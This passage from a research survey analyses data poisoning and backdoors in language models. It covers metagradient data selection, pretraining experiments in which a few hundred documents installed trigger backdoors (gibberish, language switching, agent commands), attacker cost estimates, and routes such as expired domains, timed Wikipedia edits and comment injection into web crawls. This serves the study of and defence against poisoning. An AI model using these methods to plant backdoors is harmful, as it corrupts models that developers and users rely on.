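The same method can estimate the effect of changing a poison's content. In the fitted-line example, the attacker wants a slope of 2 and the poison at input 3 has the label 3. The true derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the label is −1/6, or about −0.167. With $\lambda = 1$, the best $\theta$ is 1.053 and $u$ is 1. The derivative of the poison's loss with respect to the label is −0.158 at $\theta$ and zero at $u$, so the estimate is −0.158. With $\lambda = 10$, the estimate is −0.166. A larger $\lambda$ is more accurate here, but it also makes the two models nearly identical, and training noise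 in a neural network could hide such a small difference.

BLADE keeps $\lambda$ moderate and restarts $\theta$ from the current $u$ every 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealized version converges under smoothness assumptions, but the proof does not cover the batch-by-batch method they ran.

The BLADE experiments continued pretraining models with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, selecting 3 billion individual tokens from a pool of 5 billion. After training on mathematical web text, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.7% after ordinary training on the whole pool. RHO-1, a similar method with a fixed reference model, reached 52.5%. The BLADE run took about 76 hours on eight GPUs (roughly 600 GPU-hours), 1.6 times as long as ordinary training. A test with the smallest model used a pool of 10 billion tokens.

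In *BLISS*, Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the second derivatives but computed them on tiny proxy models. They used the implicit formula, replacing the inverse curvature with three steps of an iterative solver. A proxy with 31 million parameters chose pretraining data for a 410-million-parameter model, and one with 160 million chose it for a 1-billion-parameter model. Both larger models trained from scratch on 25 billion tokens. The bilevel optimization took 1.6% and 1.3% of the total compute, respectively.

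The data chosen for the 1-billion-parameter model also helped a model with 2.8 billion parameters. After 15 billion tokens, the larger model's average accuracy was 49.0% with this data, compared with 47.6% with data chosen by MATES, a method that estimates influence from a single training step. The averages for the 1-billion-parameter model were closer: 47.9% for BLISS, 47.5% for MATES and 46.4% for random data. Each of these averages has a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

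| Work | What it chose | Model that supplied the derivatives or scores | Largest model trained on the chosen data | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, language test | Number of copies of each example | Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B | 270,679 examples |
| Driss and colleagues | Weight of each preference | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | About 156,000 preferences |
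| Wang and colleagues | Which tokens to learn from | 13 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 5 billion tokens, 3 billion kept |
| Hao and colleagues | Which documents to keep | 160 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters | 15 billion tokens |

### Which economies an attacker could share

Attackers could divide a surrogate's training into segments, as Driss and colleagues did. With ten segments, 100 updates through the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run would cost about $3 million instead of $30 million. However, a derivative that stops at the end of a segment does not show whether the poison's effect would survive the rest of training, and an attacker who publishes a document cannot choose when the model will train on it.

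Penalty methods also work on a surrogate model. The attacker would train one copy of it on the poisoned data and another that also learns the behaviour the attacker wants, then compare the two. A scoring rule could help an attacker search a large pool of candidate documents, although a rule that relies on embeddings of each document's meaning might miss the exact wording that makes a trigger work.

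Transfer from small models to large ones is the most useful way for an attacker to save computation, because an outsider has to use a surrogate model anyway. The evidence that it works is encouraging but narrow. In the tests by Driss and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues, the small and large models belonged to the same family and their training data came from the same sources, whereas an outsider would have to guess the target's model family and data sources.

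Other ways to reduce computation require control of the training run. BLADE chooses tokens while the final model is training, using that model's current losses. It can also keep a token as context without training the model to predict it. An attacker has to choose the poison before training begins, and the developer's model will learn from every token that survives filtering unless the developer decides otherwise.

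BLISS also relies on access to the large model, because it trains the small proxy to imitate that model's outputs, using a new checkpoint in each round. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in Hao and colleagues' tests. An outsider might imitate a finished model through its public interface, but could not query a model that the developer has yet to train.

A developer can also control how much each example counts, for instance by giving it a weight of 0.37, while an attacker can only choose whether to publish it. Publishing several copies would increase the example's weight, but developers often remove duplicates.

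### Why weights are easier to optimize than wording

Rewriting 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each means choosing 250,000 tokens, whereas weighting the documents means choosing only 250 weights. The number of choices is only part of the difficulty, since BLADE made billions of yes-or-no decisions by scoring the tokens in each batch and keeping the best 60%. This works because a token's score remains a reasonable guide to whether to keep it, even when the selection of other tokens changes. Words in a document depend on each other much more closely, so the best replacement for one word may be wrong once the next word changes.

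Data selection can also affect far more of the training set than an attacker can. BLADE discarded 40% of the tokens and BLISS about 80% of the documents. The attacker's 250 documents would be about one millionth of the data in a run of 260 billion tokens. Small improvements from reweighting an entire dataset are weak evidence of what such a small share can do. But an attacker can write text that no existing pool contains, so each document could have a much larger effect than an ordinary web page.

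### From average loss to hidden behaviour

Most of these methods minimize an average loss over a broad task, while a backdoor has to affect only a few inputs. But the same methods can use data to steer a model towards a goal that isn't part of its training loss. Driss and colleagues also optimized their data weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the right order. The correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.541 to 0.625, while training directly on the ranking goal lowered it to 0.325.

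Success on broad goals has not carried over reliably to narrow ones. When Muhamed and colleagues used gradient alignment to choose backdoor examples for fine-tuning, the results were no better overall than those of an average random choice. Driss and colleagues also mixed 10,000 preferences from suspected bots into their data, and the optimization gave these preferences less weight because they made the reward model worse at the target task. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact would affect a developer's average loss much less, making it harder to detect this way. For the same reason, an improvement in that loss is weak evidence that an attacker could create such a backdoor.

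A safety experiment in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) is the closest data selection has come to an attack. Their method, TESS, also compares two models, one of which has learned from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. A small network then learns to predict the difference between the two models' losses on each training example. A developer could use its scores to remove the data most likely to weaken a model's safety training. To check the scores, the team instead fine-tuned chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from two ordinary instruction datasets.

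Across three models, harmful requests then succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 29.3% after fine-tuning on random examples. When the network was trained on one dataset and used to select examples from the other, the success rate was 48.5%. The strongest fixed ranking rule reached 42.6%, which means that much of the effect did not require a learned scorer.

Du and colleagues also trained the scorer using a model with 0.5 billion parameters and applied its choices to one with 7 billion. They report that this kept 78% of the larger model's result when the scorer chose from its own training dataset and 84% when it chose from the other one. Randomly chosen examples would have produced part of those results anyway, so the share of the improvement over random selection that carried over was probably closer to three-fifths.

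An attacker could use the same approach to find harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. But the optimization only chose among existing texts, and the chosen examples made up the entire fine-tuning set. The effect also didn't depend on a trigger, so a developer would see it in an ordinary safety test after fine-tuning.

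## Pretraining experiments with unoptimized poisons

The largest pretraining experiments on poisoning used poisons that researchers built from fixed templates, without using an algorithm to optimize their content. The largest poisoned model had 13 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the largest model in *Winter Soldier*, and trained on 26 times as much text. These experiments show what a simple attack can do at this scale, but not how much more an optimized one could do.

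### Four goals at a poison rate of 0.1%

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in pretraining data still affects a model after its developer has turned it into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then fine-tuned each model on example answers and human preferences.

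Each poisoned document was a chat between a user and an assistant, in the format of one of five existing chatbots. The victims later used a different format, since an outside attacker would not know which one to copy. The team trained separate models for each of four goals:

| Goal | What the assistant did in the poisoned chats | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Wrote random characters after a trigger | Up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger were gibberish |
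| Prompt theft | Repeated the user's prompt after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than under a handwritten extraction attack |
| Jailbreaking | Complied with harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Biased comparisons | Always favoured one product or one false claim, with no trigger | Models leaned towards the attacker's choice on new questions |

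The jailbreaking poison did affect the models, which often produced incoherent text when given the trigger. They had trained on only 5% of the data that models of this family normally get, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that a more capable model would resist it.

For the gibberish goal, the team also tried lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so these runs could not show whether success depends on the poison's share of the training data or on its total amount.

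### The same 250 documents in ever larger runs

Souly and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to answer that question. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models had far more clean text in their training data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for every combination, which produced 72 models trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens each.

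Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its outputs. A perplexity increase of 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The table shows the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the usual amount of training text. Values in the last two columns are approximate because they are based on training curves described in an account by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work.

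| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned documents seen before gibberish began | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 400 to 500 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 125 of them, so the runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of success.

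Model size and clean data increased together in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text help separate these effects because they vary the clean data fourfold while the model stays the same size. In these runs, gibberish again began after a similar number of poisoned documents, but they cover only the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters.

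The result also fits the earlier one. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 100 that failed contained about 168,000. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at 1 million tokens but not at 100,000. Their poisoned chats were shorter, so a million tokens would have required thousands of them, but their backdoor also had to survive fine-tuning, which Souly and colleagues did not test in their gibberish models.

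### Why extra clean data may not dilute a backdoor

The fitted line suggests one reason why the count could matter more than the share. Suppose the victim's model has a second parameter that applies only when a trigger is present:

$$y = \theta x + \gamma t$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so all the clean points have $t = 0$. The attacker adds one point at $x = 3$ with the trigger and the label 6. Least squares keeps the slope $\theta$ at 1 and sets $\gamma$ to 3, which fits the poison perfectly. Adding more copies of the clean data would not change this fit, because $\gamma$ has no effect when $t = 0$.

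Without a trigger, the poison has to compete with the clean data. If the training set has $k$ copies of the three clean points and $m$ copies of the poison (3, 6), the slope is

$$\theta = \frac{9k + 18m}{9k + 9m} = 1 + \frac{m}{k + m}$$

Only the ratio of $m$ to $k$ matters now, so an attacker facing ten times as much clean data needs ten times as much poison.

A neural network also learns in small steps, so one poisoned document is not enough. If each exposure closed 1% of the remaining gap between $\gamma$ and its final value, 100 exposures would close 63% of it and 250 would close 92%. A real network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training can still interfere with a backdoor. But ordinary text interferes little with a backdoor that produces random tokens after a rare trigger.

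Other inserted text does get diluted. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted passages. Its main experiment shows that models memorize the passages less when the training set is larger. A near-constant count may therefore be a property of certain backdoors, not of everything a model learns from a few documents.

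### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is a crude goal, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In each poisoned example, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger. To save compute, they started from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its original training with poisoned examples mixed in.

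The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The team also trained three checkpoints on batches of pure poison. The latest checkpoint had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest, but all three switched languages reliably after four batches. A formula the team fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data.

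Four full batches come to about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The packing may be part of the reason, because the model needed more poison in total when each batch contained more of it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, and crowding the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer steps. This complicates Anthropic's point that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could simply make it longer. If the pieces of a long page ended up in the same batch, the model might learn less from them than from the same text spread over many pages.

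The team then continued training on clean text, and the backdoor weakened slowly, over at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens). How fast it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the team tested only three mixtures, too few to explain the pattern. In one run, the model initially also reacted to phrases similar to the trigger. Clean training quickly removed this side effect but left most of the backdoor, so poison that arrives early in training may be harder to notice by the end.

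Training directly against the behaviour worked much better. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. This was meant to imitate safety training, which also teaches a model not to do what the attacker wants. Developers can do this only for behaviours they think to train against, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived ordinary fine-tuning.

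### Harder goals can take far more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a more dangerous goal, which was to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive three further stages of clean training, including reinforcement learning. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

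Here the attack failed at every model size with 250 documents. At a poison rate of 0.1% (about 500,000 documents), it succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The goal and the later training both differed from those in the gibberish experiments, so the comparison does not show which difference raised the number of documents needed.

The 93% came from the better of two poison designs. For both designs, the team prompted a language model to write the documents and didn't use an algorithm to make them more effective. The other design reached only 3% on the 4-billion-parameter model, with the same trigger, goal and poison rate. When every attempt is counted separately, the success rates were 51% for the better design and 0.1% for the other. A researcher who had tried only the weaker design could easily have concluded that such models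 resist the attack.

These experiments leave the constant-count pattern unsettled for harder goals. With a different trigger and 50,000 documents, success was 0.6% for the smallest model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 21% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). A rule based on count alone would not predict these differences. But each figure comes from one training run, and results can vary widely by chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle model that differed only in their random seeds had success rates from 24% to 84%.

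In fine-tuning, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. However, its backdoor, a hidden tool call, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack goal, and a different behaviour can require many more.

The effect of model size also depends on the attack's goal. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisons that make a model favour one of two competing answers without a trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, they shifted a 65-million-parameter model's preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 points (40%) remained after instruction tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of their shift. By contrast, larger models were more vulnerable to the agent backdoor after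 the same later training.

### A theory of the poison rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's ordinary performance. They measure the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, as a function of the poison rate $\varepsilon$. In models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned with gibberish or language switching, they found an approximate power law:

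$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training.

This is surprising because a smooth training problem should give $a = 2$. By the same implicit differentiation used for the metagradient formula, a small amount of poison shifts the trained parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g$, where $H$ is the curvature of the clean loss and $g$ is the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean data's gradient. The clean model is at the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so the damage comes only from the curvature. It therefore grows with the square of the shift, and doubling the poison rate should quadruple it.

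To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues study an exactly solvable regression problem. Its clean data are heavy-tailed, so rare, very large values carry much of the signal. The chance that a value exceeds $u$ is $u^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ makes extreme values more common. The learner clips everything above a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold preserves more of the signal but also gives the poison more influence, and the best threshold balances the two.

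The answer depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. If $q = 2$, and ignoring constants, the damage is

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \varepsilon\tau^2 \quad \text{(few examples per parameter)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Big(\frac{1}{\tau} + \varepsilon\tau\Big)^2 \quad \text{(many)}$$

The best thresholds are $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, which leave damage proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon$. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. For general $q$, the damage exponents are $q/(q+2)$ and $2 - 2/q$. A single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects when there are few examples per parameter, but plentiful clean data dilute its influence.

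In simulations of the regression problem, the exponents matched both formulas for values of $q$ from 1.5 to 4. The link to language models is more tentative because it depends on treating limited training time as a kind of clipping and on assuming that curvature has a heavy-tailed distribution. The team found numerical evidence for such a distribution in a model with 168 million parameters.

The theory predicts performance on clean text, not whether a trigger works, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the constant-count finding. It also concerns higher poison rates than most backdoor experiments use. If an attacker adds a fixed 250 documents, $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training set grows, and any positive exponent then implies less damage to ordinary performance. The backdoor could remain equally strong while becoming harder to detect from the developer's loss curve. This reasoning extends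 the power law to rates far below those it was fitted to, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small rates.

### An upper bound for one goal

The success with 250 documents is an existence proof. It shows that at least one set of 250 documents can install this backdoor in these models. An attacker who optimizes can always start from the template and keep it if nothing better turns up. In the notation of the bilevel problem, if $P_0$ is the template poison, then

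$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^{\star}(P)\big) \;\le\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^{\star}(P_0)\big) \quad \text{whenever } P_0 \in \mathcal{C}$$

So the best possible attack would need at most 250 documents for this goal, and the minimum could be 200 or 20.

The failure with 100 documents does not establish a matching lower bound, because it rules out only one way of writing them. The two designs that Hu and colleagues tried reached 3% and 93% at the same poison rate, and Muhamed and colleagues found large differences between sets of fine-tuning poisons of the same size. Either result is enough reason not to treat 100 documents as a safe level.

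The upper bound also requires $P_0$ to be in $\mathcal{C}$, the set of poisons the attacker may use. If the developer removes documents with long runs of random tokens, the template is no longer in $\mathcal{C}$ and the bound no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues think perplexity filters might catch gibberish poisons, but they expect poisons for prompt theft and biased comparisons to pass most filters. Concealed poisons had weaker results in smaller experiments, which suggests that an attacker who must disguise the behaviour may need more than 250 documents. The experiments also placed every poisoned document directly in the training set, whereas an outsider would first have to get their documents collected.

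The bound also cannot be assumed to hold for other goals or much larger models. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The best evidence is for gibberish and language switching, which they chose partly because both can be measured during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, since a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue harmful text anyway. Researchers would have to finish pretraining and then add safety training before they could tell whether the poison had worked.

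### Why researchers keep the poison fixed

A fixed template suited Souly and colleagues' question. If they had optimized a new poison for each model size, a constant poison count might have reflected better poisons at the larger sizes rather than a property of training.

Cost is another reason. The 72 models took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 700,000 dollars at the prices assumed earlier. Zhang and colleagues put their own total at $1.75 \times 10^{23}$ and say that the expense of long pretraining runs limited how many settings they could try. Hu and colleagues had enough compute for only one seed at their lower poison rates. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, call direct study at pretraining scale "effectively infeasible" and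 fine-tune existing models instead.

Optimizing a poison through complete training runs would take far more compute than these experiments did. A single exact metagradient for the 13-billion-parameter model would take almost half the compute used to train all 72 models, and 100 updates would take more than 40 times that total.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether 100 optimized documents succeed where 100 from the template failed, and these figures do not explain the absence of this simpler test. Gradient matching on a downloaded surrogate costs very little, and evaluating the finished poison would take only a few pretraining runs. At the same prices, three runs of the 13-billion-parameter model would cost about 170,000 dollars, a quarter of what the original experiments cost.

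## What reaches a web-scale training set

An outsider's poison reaches a training set intact only if a crawler copies it and the developer's software neither discards nor changes it. Researchers have measured some of these steps on real web data and simulated others, but they still have to infer almost everything about how the steps affect optimized poisons.

### Changed content behind fixed links

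Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only links and captions, and each user downloads the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten such datasets and found that some of the linked domains had expired. Anyone could buy these domains and choose which images later users would receive. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 images.

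The team bought a few of the domains and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

Some attacks need even less than 0.01% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked image-caption models like CLIP by pairing a target image with captions that described something else. Three such pairs among 3 million made the model misclassify the target in 40% of trials. A backdoor triggered by a small patch worked half the time with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01%. The attack needed "no new technical ideas" and no optimization, although training ran for 30 epochs and so repeated each pair 30 times.

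An attacker who buys domains can change the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues chose captions that already named the label they wanted and replaced their images with the target image in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 images replaced per target (0.00025% of the dataset), the trained model gave six of ten targets the chosen wrong label. In a second test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. Because simple image swaps worked this often, an attacker with this kind of access has little reason to optimize the poisons.

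Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download tool now has an option to check these hashes. The check rejects any changed file, so it works equally well against heuristic and optimized poisons, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, and three datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

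### Edits to sources that others copy

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but training sets often use periodic copies of the site. A bad edit made just before a copy is taken can stay in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that well-timed edits could get into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

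The team calculated these figures without making any edits, and expects that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below them. They notified Wikimedia and suggested delaying the release of each copy while corrections came in. In their data, of the edits that were eventually reverted, editors reverted about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day.

### How much ordinary text the developer discards

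Most pretraining text comes from much broader crawls, often through Common Crawl, a public web archive. Developers discard most of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that 9.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, less than 4%, remained after rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports keeping 22.4% of 184.9 billion documents after deleting exact copies. A poisoned document is therefore likely to be discarded even if no filter identifies it as poison.

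*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, estimates those odds for text that strangers post in public discussions on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

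A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate the other two probabilities, they replaced comments in stored pages with short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The software that extracts plain text from web pages preserved 71.9% of the inserted text.

The team then applied the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Only 5.5% of the pages passed all three, which gives

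$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. The poison itself accounts for little of the loss, since pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But an attacker could reach that share only by posting on every page with comments, which means tens of millions of pages in a single crawl. Getting 250 documents through is a more realistic goal. At 0.13%, that would take about 190,000 attempts, most of them on pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 posts.

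Both figures may be much too low. The team never posted on a live site. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account. Moderators would also delete some posts. A comment of about 50 tokens is a poor substitute for one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged about 1,700 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need more than 30 times as many comments.

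The same analysis suggests that online advertising is a poor way to get poisoned data into a training set. The team found no text ads in more than a million ad slots in stored pages, because most ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

### Poison and propaganda in real crawls

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced text that opponents of AI had put online. Some of it came from Poison Fountain, the campaign that supplies faulty text and code, and the rest came from crawler traps, which lead crawlers through endless machine-generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sources that the team had identified through Reddit.

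Only 14 of these documents came from Poison Fountain. The true number may be higher, because the service generates new text for every request, so there is no fixed wording to search for on other websites. The team also searched part of FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. In the period they searched, Common Crawl captured 36 pages from one trap, and one of those pages reached FineWeb.

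To measure filtering on a larger sample, the team collected or generated thousands of documents and ran them through reproductions of three public pipelines. The table shows how many survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
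| Crawler-trap pages imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The same poison's survival rate varied about 500-fold between pipelines, so HALFLIFE's estimate for Dolma 3 may be far off for another developer. Filtering also depended more on a document's form than on its accuracy. Most of the Poison Fountain text the filters removed broke a single formatting rule, and that rule removed genuine documentation even more often. With another trap, changing only the page format moved survival under FineWeb between 0% and 92%.

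Poison Fountain's code passed a public code-filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code. About two-thirds of the poisoned code contained errors, both before and after filtering. The team assumed that someone would upload the code to a public repository, and they did not train a model on it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested poisons from three published attacks. The poisons' survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those for the matching clean text. All three attacks use handwritten triggers or templates, so the comparison does not show how well optimized poisons would survive.

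Propaganda has entered web archives on a larger scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But archived pages do not always end up in a model's training data. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, yet DFRLab could not get Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of their content. This failure is weak evidence that Meta had excluded the pages, since models do not memorize everything they train on.

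Web-scale training sets contain large amounts of ordinary state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that 118 million state media articles remained in the FineWeb datasets after filtering and deduplication. These articles made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025 and 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched 3.1 million Chinese documents in another open dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese text, to state-coordinated media.

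Much of this material was written for human readers and some comes from independent public broadcasters, so not all of it is poison. Its presence still shows that a well-resourced publisher can get a lot of fluent text into training data. Waight and colleagues also continued training a 13-billion-parameter model on state-coordinated articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers to Chinese prompts about Chinese politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

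A developer can respond by excluding known sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions. Like a hash check, a blocklist works regardless of how the attacker wrote the text, but only if the developer knows the source.

### What curation could do to an optimized poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of heuristic poison. Claims that one product or company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while random characters survived in only 1.2%. For poisons that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time, and a model can't learn the intended backdoor without it.

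The optimized poisons in *Winter Soldier* were jumbled word fragments, so rewriting would probably destroy them too. Even a fluent optimized poison might not survive rewriting. Thrush and colleagues used ordinary-looking paraphrases to draw a QR code in a model's weights, but the effect may have depended on details that another round of paraphrasing would change. Small changes may do less damage, since the *Winter Soldier* poisons still had some effect on a model that split the text into different tokens.

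Deduplication could be a bigger problem for that attack. It relied on repeating 64 short poisons, and each would appear about seven times in the 120,000 tokens that Bouaziz and colleagues thought necessary. *Olmo 3* describes removing repeated passages as well as duplicate documents, which could eliminate most of the copies. The attacker could instead compute about 470 different poisons, which would take a modest amount of computation with gradient matching, but nobody has shown that these would work as well.

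Filtering also removes documents unpredictably. If an attacker's documents all serve the same purpose, the attacker can compensate by publishing more of them. Compensating is harder if the documents depend on one another, as they did in Muhamed and colleagues' set of four fine-tuning examples. If each had an independent 5.5% chance of surviving, all four would survive about once in 110,000 attempts.

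An attacker could try to account for these losses during optimization. If $T$ is the random process that drops or alters parts of the poison, the problem becomes

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^{\star}(T(P))\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over possible outcomes. Geiping and colleagues did something similar for images when they included random cropping and flipping in the optimization. Text curation is harder to include because a filter's decision to keep or delete a page has no useful derivative. The attacker would have to try many versions on a copy of the pipeline, and a large developer's pipeline is usually private.

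Graf and colleagues tried a simpler form of this, in which a language model repeatedly revised comments using feedback from the public filters. The revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. One likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, so a short comment barely affects the score. The results for page format suggest that an attacker who controls the whole page has more to adjust. Graf and colleagues optimized the comments only for survival, and no published experiment appears to have optimized a pretraining poison for both survival and its effect on the trained model.

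## Experiments that poisoned fine-tuning and later training

An attacker who works as a data contractor, or who uploads a dataset that others download, avoids most of the losses from crawling and filtering. Fine-tuning runs are also short enough to repeat many times, so an attacker can optimize a poison most easily at this stage. Most studies of fine-tuning attacks still use heuristic poisons, though a few optimize one part of the attack, such as the trigger.

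### Why optimization is easier here

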